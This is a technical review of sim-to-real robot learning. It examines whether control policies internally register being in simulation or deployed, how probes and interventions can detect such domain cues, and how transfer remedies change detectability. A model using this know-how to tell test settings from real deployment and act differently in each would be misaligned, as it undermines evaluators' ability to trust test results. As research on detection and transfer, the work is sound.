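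Kumar and colleagues also had the real robot cross an oily plastic sheet with plastic over its feet. Two of the eight estimated numbers changed when the feet began to slip, and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The network had detected a slippery floor, which could also have occurred in simulation. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the method to a two-legged robot and fine-tuned the policy to cope with imperfect estimates.

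### Newer policies for drones and walking robots

More recently, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) found the same ability in a very small network. In *RAPTOR*, they trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, then trained a single recurrent policy to imitate them all. This policy has 2,084 parameters, and it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kg without further training.

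Training did not require the policy to estimate the quadrotor's physical properties, but a linear probe of its memory predicted the ratio of thrust to weight in new simulated flights with an $R^2$ of 0.949, accounting for about 95% of the variance. The mean squared error was 0.047, which means a typical error of about 0.2 for ratios of up to 5. The test flights used the same 1,000 quadrotors as the imitation training, so the result is weak evidence about how well the probe would work on unfamiliar ones. The probe itself is unlikely to have memorised the 1,000 quadrotors, since a linear function of 16 memory values is too simple to do so.

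Explicit estimates can still improve performance. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) compares policies for a legged robot that carries a payload across narrow beams. With 8 kg on an 8 cm beam, the baseline succeeded 41.7% of the time, and supervised estimates of the robot's inertia raised this to 62.0%. Implicit dynamics features, which have no assigned physical meaning, raised it to 91.7% alone and 95.3% when combined with the estimates.

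### Why estimating parameters is not recognising reality

None of these policies has to represent whether it is in simulation, because each can treat the real robot as one more simulated robot with unknown parameters. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) illustrates this with a decoder that turns a policy's compressed history into a distribution of physical models, each of which can run as a simulation that approximates the real system under the same policy. The decoder also outputs simulated systems for histories recorded on real hardware, and it has no output that stands for "real".

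Some of the real quadrotors oscillated slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspected that velocity readings were arriving late, which would distort the policy's estimate of how the craft responded to its commands. When they delayed the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, the same oscillation appeared. The policy was responding to the delay, both in simulation and on the real quadrotors.

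Unfamiliarity would be no better a guide to whether the policy is deployed. The known thrust-to-weight ratios of the real quadrotors ranged from about 1.75 to 3.9, within the training limit of 5. The most extreme craft in the tests, with a ratio of about 12, was simulated. If the policy's memory registered only unusual ratios, it would flag that simulated craft and none of these real ones.

Parameter estimates can also mislead a researcher who probes for the domain. If the policy's memory contains an accurate friction estimate, a probe can use it to recognise one particular table, just as a domain classifier can. But the link between that table's friction and reality comes from the researcher's labels, not from anything in the policy's training.

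The remedy is to add simulated episodes with the same friction as the real table. In the notation used earlier, with $D$ for the domain and $H$ for the activations, the relevant quantity is

$$I(D;H\mid\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the physical parameters. It measures how much the activations reveal about the domain to someone who already knows those parameters. If the memory contains only a friction estimate that is equally accurate in both settings, the quantity is zero. A positive value would mean that the activations carry some other difference between the two settings, which might still be as mundane as the colour of the table.

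### Probing and its controls

A researcher can test whether a policy's activations differ between simulation and the real world by running the policy in both, recording the activations of one layer, and training a probe to predict the setting from them. The result is easy to misread without several controls.

As with a domain classifier, the test set should contain only unseen episodes, preferably from new environments, such as ones with a different table or camera mount. Akkaya and colleagues tested their probes in new environments, created by sampling new parameter values.

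A linear probe on a layer with 512 activations can almost always separate 40 episodes perfectly, whatever their labels. The researcher can run the same permutation test on the probe as on a domain classifier, shuffling the labels and retraining each time. Over many shuffles, balanced accuracy on held-out episodes should average about 50%. A higher average suggests that the training and test episodes are not really separate.

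Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, indicates how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the input alone. If the real images are brighter, even random filters will probably pass the brightness on, and a probe could score 100% on a network that has learned nothing. Random weights can also destroy information, as a random projection did in Ben-David and colleagues' text experiments, so each network needs its own baseline. For the Rubik's Cube hand, the first time step served a similar purpose. The memory held almost nothing about the cube yet, and the probes scored near chance.

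Akkaya and colleagues also compared four block-turning policies trained in increasingly varied simulations. Probe accuracy for cube size rose from 68% to 83%, which suggests that training on varied physics improved the policies' estimates of size. But the policies trained in the most varied simulations had also trained for longer. If each probe used its own policy's range of sizes, the wider ranges would also have made large and small cubes easier to tell apart.

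Researchers should probe several layers, because high accuracy means different things at different depths. Just after the images enter the network, it may reflect little more than a difference between simulated and real images. Near the output, it means that information distinguishing the two is still available where the network chooses an action. A simple probe may even score higher on a later layer than on an earlier one, if the network has made that information easier to extract.

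*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the memory of fully trained recurrent policies moves through cycles as they interact with their environment. If a real robot walks slightly more slowly than a simulated one, the two will be at different points in their stride two seconds into an episode, and a probe applied to activations recorded at that time may detect only this difference. Tests of recurrent policies should therefore also compare activations from the same phase of the stride, which removes the difference.

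### Co-training on simulated and real pushes

Policies trained on both domains are a more promising place to look for domain recognition. Wei and colleagues studied their block-pushing task in detail, in which a robot arm has to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The policy receives the pusher's position and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and it outputs positions for the pusher to move to. It is a diffusion policy, so it starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps until a short sequence of actions remains.

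A person controlled the real robot remotely to record the real demonstrations, while a planning program generated the simulated ones. The two datasets therefore differ in their images, physics and style of pushing. Wei and colleagues trained more than 40 policies for the real robot and tested them in over 800 trials. They also trained 200 policies that they tested in more than 40,000 simulated trials.

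Policies trained only on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 of 20 real trials, respectively. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the best result to 14 of 20 with 10 real demonstrations and 19 of 20 with 50. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards.

In a simulated version of the experiment, prediction error on unseen demonstrations from the target setting fell steadily as the training data grew. The fitted curve implies that doubling the simulated data reduced the error by about 21%, and doubling the data from the target setting reduced it by about 24%. Success rates eventually levelled off as Wei and colleagues added simulated data, and only more data from the target setting raised the level at which they plateaued.

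They probed four of the policies trained for the real robot. The third column gives the share of training samples drawn from real data.

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Real share of training samples | Probe accuracy at the observation embedding | Probe accuracy at the final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
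| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

The observation embedding is the network's summary of its camera images and pusher position. A score of 100% there is unsurprising, since simulated and real images differ in lighting and colour, and an untrained network might well give the same result. Wei and colleagues give more weight to the result for the final activation. They argue that the policies preserve information about the domain because it is important for predicting actions.

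The probes alone don't establish that interpretation, though it is reasonable. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for keeping useless information, so a difference in lighting could remain in the last layer without affecting the action. The final activation also nearly determines the action, so if the block tended to lie in different places in the simulated and real recordings, a probe could partly infer the domain from the pushes needed in each.

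Wei and colleagues don't report results for a shuffled-label control or an untrained network, and they don't describe how they trained the probes. In the last row of the table, a probe that labelled every demonstration as simulated would be right 99.5% of the time on the original mixture, compared with the reported 93%. The reported accuracies are informative only if the test data were much more evenly balanced than that mixture.

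The policies' behaviour agrees with the probe results. In the simulated version, a co-trained policy moved the block towards its goal at a pace much closer to that of the target-domain demonstrations than to that of the demonstrations from the other simulator. Wei and colleagues also compared a policy's actions with the most similar examples in its training data. In a real trial, most of the closest matches came from real demonstrations, although there were ten times as many simulated ones. In a simulated trial, most came from simulated demonstrations. This second result is weaker than it appears because the similarity measure includes the observation embedding, in which two real images are close partly because both look real, regardless of what the policy does next.

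### When recognising the domain improves performance

The incentive follows from the way a co-trained policy learns. Lei and colleagues derive the best possible prediction for a network trained with squared error on a mixture of data. Let $\alpha$ be the real share of the training samples, $b$ the information the network has retained, and $A$ the demonstrated action. The best prediction is

$$f^*(b)=\frac{\alpha\,p_r(b)\,\mathbb{E}_r[A\mid b]+(1-\alpha)\,p_s(b)\,\mathbb{E}_s[A\mid b]}{\alpha\,p_r(b)+(1-\alpha)\,p_s(b)}.$$

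The weight on the average real action is the posterior probability that $b$ came from real data, with $\alpha$ as the prior. A network that minimises its training error therefore behaves as if it had used Bayes' rule to infer the domain, even though its training objective doesn't include identifying the domain.

Suppose the right push is 4 cm in reality and 2 cm in simulation, and 75% of the training samples are real. If $b$ is equally likely in both domains, the best prediction is 3.5 cm, which is wrong in both. If $b$ is 99 times as likely in real data, the prediction is 3.99 cm for a real push. Without any information about the domain, the average squared error rises by

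$$\alpha(1-\alpha)(a_r-a_s)^2 = 0.75\times0.25\times2^2 = 0.75\ \text{cm}^2,$$

where $a_r$ and $a_s$ are the two correct pushes. If the pushes were the same, the extra error would be zero and the network would gain nothing by telling the domains apart. A diffusion policy applies the formula to each step of noise removal, so without a domain cue it tends to choose sometimes the real push and sometimes the simulated one, instead of a compromise between them.

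To test this incentive, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator, called the target, so that they could control both the images and the physics. The target had warmer light, shadows and more complete physics. A person again provided the target demonstrations. The researchers trained policies on 50 of these and 2,000 demonstrations from the first simulator, then measured their success in the target.

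A policy trained with identical physics in the two simulators did 15.5% better than one trained with the smallest physics difference tested. Making the images identical also improved performance when the physics matched. When the physics differed, identical images lowered performance slightly unless the network also received a domain label.

The drop alone is not very convincing, because with up to 200 trials per policy and success rates around 80%, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The whole pattern is more convincing. Adding the label restored performance, and matching the images did not hurt when the physics was the same. Neither result would be expected if matching the images had simply damaged the data. Both fit the formula, in which the cue is useful only when the domains require different actions.

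This incentive may come from differences between the demonstrators as well as from different physics. An imitation learner has to copy whatever its demonstrations contain, and the person and the planning program probably pushed the block differently even in identical situations. The formula rewards a network for separating two demonstrators just as it does for separating two sets of physics.

Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other manipulation tasks, in which an arm assembled a nut, hung up a mug and put a mug away. They varied the differences between two simulators and trained policies on 50 demonstrations from the target simulator and about 3,000 from the other. On two of the three tasks, policies did better when both physics and appearance differed than when only physics did, presumably because the appearance indicated which physics applied.

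Too much separation can also reduce performance. When Lei and colleagues trained the network to make the domains more distinct, average success fell from 52% to 47%. In a small artificial example, they found that a network learned little from the larger data set when its internal representations of the two domains were far apart, and mixed up the domains' actions when the representations coincided. The best network kept the representations close but distinguishable. This may also explain why identical images helped Wei and colleagues when the physics matched, since the network could treat all the demonstrations as one data set without first learning that two different-looking tables were equivalent.

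Wei and colleagues tested only one task, and Lei and colleagues extended the experiments to three more. All of these policies learned by imitation from both simulation and the real world. The results therefore provide little evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation alone, where there are no real actions to imitate and the domain never varies. They do suggest that a policy can learn to recognize its domain through ordinary training, without a special objective, wherever the data contain a domain cue and the right action differs between domains.

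### Changing the cue while holding the task fixed

In the comparison of simulators, each change to the training data produced a new policy. The comparison can therefore show that a cue is useful during training, but not that a finished policy acts on it. To test that, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the policy and the task the same.

Suppose the real tabletop is rougher than the simulated one, and a policy makes a 3 cm push in simulation and a 4 cm push in reality. The policy may be responding to the friction or to the appearance of the images. Both explanations predict the same pushes when the images and friction are both simulated or both real, but different pushes when one is simulated and the other is real. The push distances in this example are invented.

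| Images | Surface | Policy that uses only friction | Policy that uses only appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Smooth | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Real | Rough | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Simulated | Rough | 4 cm | 3 cm |
| Real | Smooth | 3 cm | 4 cm |

The researcher can create the mixed settings without editing images, by raising the friction in the simulator and putting the real robot on a smoother table. Other physical differences may remain, so the researcher should match the simulated and real surfaces by how the puck moves on them, not just by the friction value in the software.

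Akkaya and colleagues intervened similarly on the Rubik's Cube policy. They ran 10,000 simulated trials, each with a goal of 50 flips, and disturbed the policy after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Without any disturbance, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds after the first flip and settled near 4 seconds. They included only trials that reached 50 flips in these averages, because otherwise the hardest environments would have dropped out early and made even a policy that learned nothing appear to speed up.

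In one set of trials, the researchers erased the policy's memory without changing the environment. The policy took longer on the next flip and then recovered its speed, so the slowdown must have come from losing the memory. In another set, they kept the memory and changed the physics. This slowed the policy down and also made it fail more often, probably because it was still acting on outdated estimates.

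These tests show that the policy uses its memory, but they do not isolate the effect of any one item in it. Erasing the memory removes any estimates of size, mass and friction together. Erasing a co-trained policy's memory would remove its estimates of physics along with any memory of the domain, so the test could not separate their effects.

A domain label is easier to isolate. Wei and colleagues gave some policies a label for the training environment and used classifier-free guidance, a technique that adjusts how strongly a label influences a diffusion model. During training, the network sometimes receives the label and sometimes does not. When it is in use, the sampler combines both noise predictions for the same observation:

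$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+\lambda)\,\epsilon_{\text{label}}-\lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{no label}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the label has its ordinary effect, which a positive $\lambda$ exaggerates. In the simulated version of the task, labelled policies outperformed ordinary co-training at $\lambda=0$ but not at positive values. Only the strength of the label changed between these settings, so the difference in performance between them must come from the label. However, the images still revealed the domain, so the experiment tested an extra cue rather than the visual cues that an ordinary co-trained policy would have to rely on.

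Lei and colleagues also tried negative values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=-0.5$, the sampler averages the predictions with and without the label, which weakens the label's effect and improved performance in simulation. On the real robot, they tested this setting with a method that combines a domain label with training to make the remaining features similar across domains. Across three tasks and three mixtures of data, the policies succeeded in 147 of 270 trials at $\lambda=-0.5$ and 141 of 270 at $\lambda=0$. This difference of about 2 percentage points is well within the range of chance. Lei and colleagues report a larger gain, from an average of 18.6 to 21 successes out of 30, but those averages match the results from the best mixture for each task.

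To test whether the appearance of the images affects the policy's actions, a researcher could redraw the simulated frames of a recorded episode to look real, leaving the object positions and past actions unchanged, and compare the policy's next actions on the two versions. Using a recording matters because, in a live trial, one different action would lead to different states, and later differences in action could come from those states instead of the images. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* applies the same principle by feeding identical hardware histories to the original policy and to controllers built from the decoded parameters, then comparing their motor commands to find out whether the parameters explain the policy's adaptation.

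A diffusion policy should start from the same random numbers for the original and edited images, since otherwise its actions would differ even if the images were identical. The test also needs a second edit that changes the images by a similar amount without making them look more real, such as a new wood grain on the simulated table. If both edits change the action equally, the policy may just be sensitive to unfamiliar images.

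A researcher can also edit the activations directly. Suppose a linear probe separates the domains along a direction $u$ of length 1, and $c$ is the midpoint between the average simulated and average real activations. Replacing the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h-2\big[(h-c)\cdot u\big]\,u$$

reverses the probe's reading and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. If the policy uses this information, its action should shift towards the one it would take in the other domain. An edit of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. The probe has to come from episodes with matched physics, or the edit may reverse an estimate of friction instead.

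If the action doesn't change, the researcher should train a new probe at every later layer, using the edited activations and the original domain labels. The network may encode the domain along several directions. If it does, the new probe will still identify the domain, which means the edit has not removed the cue.

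## Narrowing the gap and its effect on detectability

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the gap between simulation and reality as far as is practical, then training the policy to cope with what remains. System identification and scene reconstruction make the simulator resemble one robot or room, while domain randomisation makes it more varied than any real room. Adversarial feature learning removes traces of the domain from the network's internal features, and training on real data gives the policy examples of the deployment setting.

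Researchers judge these remedies almost entirely by success on the real robot. Some remedies that raise success should also make simulation easier to recognise. Few experiments have measured this, so researchers mostly have to infer the effect on detectability from how the methods work.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification turns the replay test into a fitting procedure. Engineers record commands and motions on the real robot, replay the commands in the simulator, and search for the parameter values $\theta$ that minimise the replay error:

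$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}(\theta).$$

Teams fit the simulator's masses, friction, delays and control frequencies to recordings from the robot. They then train a policy with those values, run it on the robot and repeat the fit with the new recordings, because the trained policy reaches states that the first recordings missed.

The method suits a robot whose physics is well understood and whose surroundings will stay the same. It is a poor choice for a robot that works on many tables, or on a single table whose surface wears. For example, a friction value fitted to a new plastic sheet becomes inaccurate as sliding polishes the plastic.

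Aljalbout and colleagues call system identification crucial for transfer in navigation, walking and manipulation, but their survey gives no trial counts that isolate its effect. Kadian and colleagues searched over simulator settings and improved predictions of real-world scores, but they did not show that the robot succeeded more often.

A typical failure occurs when the fitted parameters compensate for a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Suppose a real joint has a tenth of a degree of slack, and the recordings contain only slow reversals at 5 degrees per second. The motor takes 20 milliseconds to cross the slack, so a simulator without slack can match the recordings by adding a 20-millisecond delay at each reversal. At 50 degrees per second, the real pause shrinks to 2 milliseconds but the simulated one stays at 20, so the fit has made the simulator less accurate for fast movements.

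When a simulator lacks a mechanism, engineers can instead train a network, called a residual model, on the differences between simulated and recorded motion. Some residual models correct the simulator's predicted states, and others alter the commands it receives. Aljalbout and colleagues cite residual models of aerodynamic forces on fast quadrotors and of friction that an analytical model left out. Such corrections are probably reliable only for motions similar to those in the recordings.

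A good fit between the simulator's physics and the real system should lower the accuracy of a domain classifier that sees only motion. It does not change the images, so a classifier with camera input would do as well as before. If physical parameters never vary in training, the policy also gains less from estimating them, so its memory should contain less information that a probe could use to identify the domain. The evidence in the survey concerns performance and does not test either prediction.

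### Rebuilding a real scene

Scene reconstruction goes further and copies the appearance of the deployment site. Sato and colleagues built DREAM mainly to produce training data. It works as follows:

1. A person films the workspace for about a minute. Software works out where the camera was in each frame and fits a Gaussian splat, a cloud of soft coloured blobs that reproduces the scene from new angles.
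2. The software finds the robot in the cloud and compares it with a model of the arm, which fixes the scale and position of everything else.
3. It separates the arm from the background and adds movable models of the objects, made from a few photographs.
4. A language model translates the written instruction into goals, and a planner computes arm movements that achieve them.
5. The system adapts 50 planned demonstrations to new object positions, discards failed attempts, renders the rest as camera images and trains the policy on them.

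Sato and colleagues trained two policies, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on either 1,000 generated demonstrations or 100 that a person recorded by controlling the real arm. Both policies take camera images and a written instruction. With generated data, π0.5 put the block into the bowl in 14 of 15 real trials, against 13 of 15 with human data. Generated data also gave one more success than human data for SmolVLA on the block task and for π0.5 on the fruit task. On the fruit task, however, SmolVLA succeeded once with generated data and 4 times with human data. Apart from that case, ten times as many generated demonstrations seem to have worked about as well as the human ones.

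The approach makes sense for a fixed workspace with rigid objects, when human demonstrations are expensive. DREAM took 36 minutes to produce its first demonstration for the block task and 95 minutes for the fruit task, and became faster than human collection after 73 and 168 demonstrations, respectively. It is less reliable on longer tasks, with the planner succeeding every time on the block but only 62% of the time on the fruit. The system rejected about two thirds of the adapted attempts on both tasks.

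These experiments measured performance, not detectability. Because the rendered background comes from the real table, an image classifier should find fewer differences between simulated and real images than it would with an ordinary renderer, but it could probably still tell them apart. DREAM combines the splats without tracing new light paths, so the moving arm presumably casts no moving shadow. Sato and colleagues also found frequent wrist rotations and redundant movements in the generated demonstrations. A classifier that sees actions could recognise these, although they are signs of the planner and the adaptation step more than of the simulator.

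The same evidence is missing for learned simulators. The 2026 results for video models such as RoboWorld show how well simulated scores predict real ones, but not whether a classifier can tell generated frames from camera frames.

### Randomising the simulator

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a compact statement of what randomisation optimises. Let $x$ be the part of the scene that matters, such as an object's position, and $e$ the part that doesn't, such as its texture. The simulator draws both, renders an observation $o(x,e)$, and training minimises

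$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_e\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\mid x,e}\big[\ell(o(x,e),y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong one. If $y$ doesn't depend on $e$, this encourages the network to ignore $e$. Friction is different, because the right push does depend on it, so a policy that ignored it would lose reward.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects from a single webcam image. They covered the simulated table, floor, background and robot in random colours, gradients and checks, varied the lights and camera, and added as many as ten distracting objects. The network never trained on an image of the real scene. On 480 real images, its average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using the network's estimates and a motion planner picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

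Varying the textures and including distracting objects in training improved accuracy, but adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 textures. When distracting objects were present, networks trained without them had an average error of 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method.

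Randomisation is a natural choice when engineers don't know the real parameters, or expect them to change from one site to another. One weakness is that a person has to choose what varies. Terrain generators for outdoor robots, for example, often build landscapes from a few adjustable shapes that look little like real ground. Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), in *ADEPT*, use a diffusion model to generate terrain instead. Their system weights each existing terrain by

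$$w=\exp\!\left[-(s-\bar s)^2/\sigma^2\right],$$

where $s$ is the policy's success rate there and $\bar s$ is the rate at which it learns most. The system adds noise to the terrains, averages them with these weights, and has the diffusion model turn the result into a new landscape. With $\bar s=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.2$, a terrain that the policy crosses 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.78, and one that it crosses 90% of the time gets 0.02. If the training set has little variety, the system adds more noise, which makes the new terrain less like the old.

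Yu, Xu and Liu report that the resulting policy outperformed ones trained on procedurally generated or natural terrain. This result also concerns performance. Earlier, *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) applied randomisation to learned simulators, training a policy across many versions of one learned model so that it might also work in the true environment.

### Whether reality becomes one more variant

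Tobin and colleagues suggested that with enough variability, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Their results only partly support this. The network's error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and three to five times as large on real ones. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting to the simulated data. The robot could still grasp objects because a gripper can tolerate an error of about a centimetre.

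The comparison is not decisive, because all 480 real images came from one camera position and some simulated variants may have been just as hard. A better test would compare the real error with the spread of errors across individual simulated variants. If one variant in ten had an error above 1.5 cm, the real scene's error would not be unusual.

Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, state the hypothesis formally. If $\phi_{\text{real}}$ are the parameters that describe the real world, randomisation assumes that $P_{\text{DR}}(\phi_{\text{real}})>0$, meaning that the simulator could have drawn them. To find out how well this holds for a given policy, they use the policy's own activations:

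1. Run the policy in the simulated settings it trained on and record the activations of one layer.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to those activations.
3. Give the policy real images of the task and calculate how probable the resulting activations are under the mixture.
4. Rescale this score and the policy's success in a fresh set of simulated settings to run from 0 to 1, and multiply them.

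One study trained 60 policies to lift a cube, using 20 randomisation settings, and tested each policy in 49 real-world attempts. Success ranged from 0% to 92%, which shows that randomisation doesn't reliably make reality look like another variation of the simulation. In 87% of 225 comparisons, the combined score ranked the policies better than simulated success did. The advantage was large when the simulated tests used no randomisation and small when they used a lot.

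This suggests that real images were more novel to policies that transferred badly. The evidence is indirect, because these probabilities also depend on how widely each policy's activations spread. Leibovich and colleagues used the score to rank policies. They did not test whether real images were novel to any one policy, which would require scoring new simulated images in the same way. If real images scored lower than 99% of the new simulated ones, the policy would be representing them as unlike its training data.

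Even a policy for which reality is a familiar variant may have trained in a simulator that is easy to recognise. Suppose a share $w$ of simulated episodes follows the real distribution exactly, and the rest never resemble reality. The best balanced accuracy of a domain classifier is then

$$1-\frac{w}{2}.$$

If one simulated episode in a thousand is realistic, a classifier can tell simulated episodes from real ones with 99.95% accuracy by learning, for example, that chequered tables appear only in simulation. A widely randomised simulator therefore tends to be easier to recognise than a well-fitted one.

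The effect of domain randomisation on the policy depends on what is varied. Randomising textures encourages a network to ignore appearance, which should weaken the visual cues in its later layers that distinguish simulation from the real world. Randomising physics, as was done for the Rubik's Cube hand, rewards the policy for storing estimates of physical properties, which a probe could use to identify a particular real robot.

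### Combinations of parameters and missing mechanisms

A simulator can cover the real value of every parameter and still misrepresent how the parameters occur together. Suppose a robot has stiff joints and slow motors on cold days, neither on warm days, and half its days are cold. A simulator that draws stiffness and slowness independently, each half the time, gets both frequencies right. But half of its episodes combine stiff joints with fast motors or loose joints with slow ones, which never happens in reality.

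The total variation distance between the two settings is 0.5, so an observer who could measure both properties would reach a balanced accuracy of 75% after one episode. After ten independent episodes, the accuracy would be 99.95%, because the simulator would almost certainly have produced a combination that no real robot has. The policy might still work well, even though half of its training was on robots with such combinations.

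Conversely, a realistic combination may be possible but extremely rare. Peng and colleagues randomised 95 parameters. If a draw counted as realistic only when every parameter fell in the correct half of its range, the chance with independent, uniform draws would be about 1 in $4\times10^{28}$. Randomisation still works because most combinations of most parameters hardly affect the task. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that use recorded real data to choose the ranges. A method that fits the parameters jointly could also recover the link between stiffness and slowness.

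No choice of ranges helps if the simulator lacks a mechanism that the real robot has. The condition $P_{\text{DR}}(\phi_{\text{real}})>0$ requires that some setting of the simulator describe reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that no setting does, and consider randomisation unlikely to succeed in that case. For example, if a simulator doesn't model gear slack, no friction value will make a joint pause only when it reverses, so that pause will be new to the policy when it is deployed.

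### Hiding the domain from the policy

Another family of methods uses unlabelled real data to make simulated and real inputs look alike to the policy. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) divides these methods into pixel-level methods, which redraw simulated images to look real, and feature-level methods, which leave the images unchanged and align the network's internal representations. Redrawing an image can alter the content of the scene as well as its style.

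In the adversarial version, an encoder $f$ turns observations into features, a policy head $\pi$ turns features into actions, and a discriminator $d$ tries to label the features as simulated or real. Training solves

$$\min_{f,\pi}\;\max_d\;\; L_{\text{task}}(f,\pi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(f,d),$$

where $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the discriminator's error. Each round has two steps. The discriminator learns to label the current features, and then the encoder changes to increase the discriminator's error while keeping the actions correct. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task performance the encoder may give up to hide the domain.

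The difference between simulated and real images that alignment must hide is usually large. *BIFROST* (2026) passed simulated and real images of a tabletop robot through a standard network trained on everyday photographs, and the features formed separate clusters for the two domains. Alignment is most useful when this difference is irrelevant to the task and the team has real images but few real actions, because the discriminator needs only domain labels.

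Matching the feature distributions of simulated and real data can destroy information when the two data sets contain tasks in different proportions. Suppose 80% of real episodes call for a push and 20% for a lift, while simulated episodes are split evenly. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a policy that acts only on them must push in the same share $q$ of episodes in both. It is wrong in at least $|0.8-q|$ of real episodes and $|q-0.5|$ of simulated ones. These error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, even if the right action for every episode is obvious from the image.

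It can also remove a physical estimate that the policy needs. If the real table's friction always falls in a narrow part of the simulated range, an accurate friction estimate almost gives away the domain. The discriminator will use it, so the encoder will learn to blur it, and the policy will no longer know how hard to push. In general, hiding the domain costs nothing only if

$$I(D;A^*\mid b)=0,$$

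where $D$ is the domain, $A^*$ the correct action and $b$ the features that remain. In words, knowing the domain must not help to choose the action once the policy has those features. Wood grain can usually go, but friction can go only if the same action works on every surface.

Lei and colleagues found that closer alignment between the simulated and real domains generally correlated with higher success, but the correlation turned negative once policies could no longer tell the domains apart. Adversarial alignment, another alignment method and domain-label guidance each often gave small or unstable gains when used alone. Combining alignment with a domain label worked better. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) reports that matching feature statistics across whole data sets often disrupted structure relevant to the task. Its method, based on optimal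 transport, matches simulated and real examples more selectively and performed better.

Feature alignment doesn't affect an external classifier that sees the policy's raw inputs. Inside the policy, it lowers the accuracy of the discriminator used in training, but a new and stronger probe may still identify the domain. Joint angles may also bypass the aligned layer. If the discriminator sees one frame at a time, a policy with memory can combine the remaining domain information across frames, as it can with the timing signal. If the aligned layer contained no domain information over the whole history, and nothing bypassed it, the policy's actions could not depend on the domain.

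### Training on real data

The most direct remedy is to give the policy real data, either by fine-tuning it after simulation or by co-training it on real and simulated data. In the simplest form of co-training, the team collects real demonstrations, draws a share $\alpha$ of training samples from them, minimises $\alpha L_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sim}}$, and adjusts $\alpha$ after real tests. This worked well for Wei and colleagues but gave only marginal gains in *BIFROST*, which had 200 real trajectories and attributes the result to large differences between simulated and real observations.

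Zhang, Qi and Yang (2026), in *BEACON*, let the algorithm decide which simulated data to trust. It measures the distance $d_i$ from each short simulated sequence to the nearest real ones in the policy's feature space, divided by the typical distance between real sequences. Leaving out terms that keep the weights stable, it then minimises

$$\sum_i q_i\,(\ell_i+\lambda_d d_i)$$

over both the policy and the weights $q_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the imitation error. The algorithm updates the policy and the weights in turn, and simulated sequences that look unlike reality or that the policy fits badly count for less.

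Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could tell the domains apart from a policy's features. It did so with 100% accuracy for an ordinary co-trained policy. With BEACON, its accuracy was 87% in one case and 59% in another, where chance is 50%. BEACON therefore brought the domains closer without an adversary, but both domains were simulated and differed in texture, so the result doesn't establish that BEACON hides the difference between simulation and reality. A nonlinear classifier might also have done better.

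When direct transfer fails, the simulator can still help a robot collect useful real data, as in Wagenmaker and colleagues' puck task. They attribute this to exploring taking less precision than solving the task.

Real data is expensive, but simulation reduces how much a team needs. Behdin and colleagues cite a grasping project that used 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000. They object that randomisation, system identification and adaptation all assume engineers can close the gap before deployment, but robots wear out and their surroundings change. They argue for policies that keep learning after deployment. Training would never end for such a policy, so the only remaining question would be whether its actions have real effects.

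Adaptation changes the policy but not the simulator or the sensors, so an external classifier can separate simulated from real data as easily as before. Real inputs are no longer novel to the policy, and it now has examples of both domains from which it can learn to tell them apart. Ordinary co-training favors learning this distinction whenever the correct actions differ between domains.

### Effects of the remedies compared

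In the table, "should" marks an inference from how the method works.

| Remedy | Performance in reality | Accuracy of a classifier on the policy's inputs | Domain information inside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | Often improves, but trial counts that isolate the effect are lacking | Should fall for motion and stay the same for images | Should fall for physical cues |
| Scene reconstruction | 14 of 15 trials with generated data, 13 of 15 with human data | Should fall for images, with shadows and movement style remaining | Unknown |
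| Randomised appearance | 38 of 40 grasps | Should rise if most variants are unrealistic | Should fall in later layers; novelty scores vary between policies |
| Randomised physics | 89% of 28 puck trials with memory; 0 of 10 for a memoryless policy without randomisation | Should rise if the ranges are wide | Physical estimates improve, and these can reveal a particular robot |
| Adversarial alignment | Small or unstable gains alone, better with a domain label | Unchanged | Falls at the aligned layer, but may survive elsewhere |
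| Training on real data | From 10 to 19 of 20 trials when simulated data joins 50 real demonstrations | Unchanged | Probes find it with 74% to 93% accuracy at the last layer; reweighting lowered it between two simulators |

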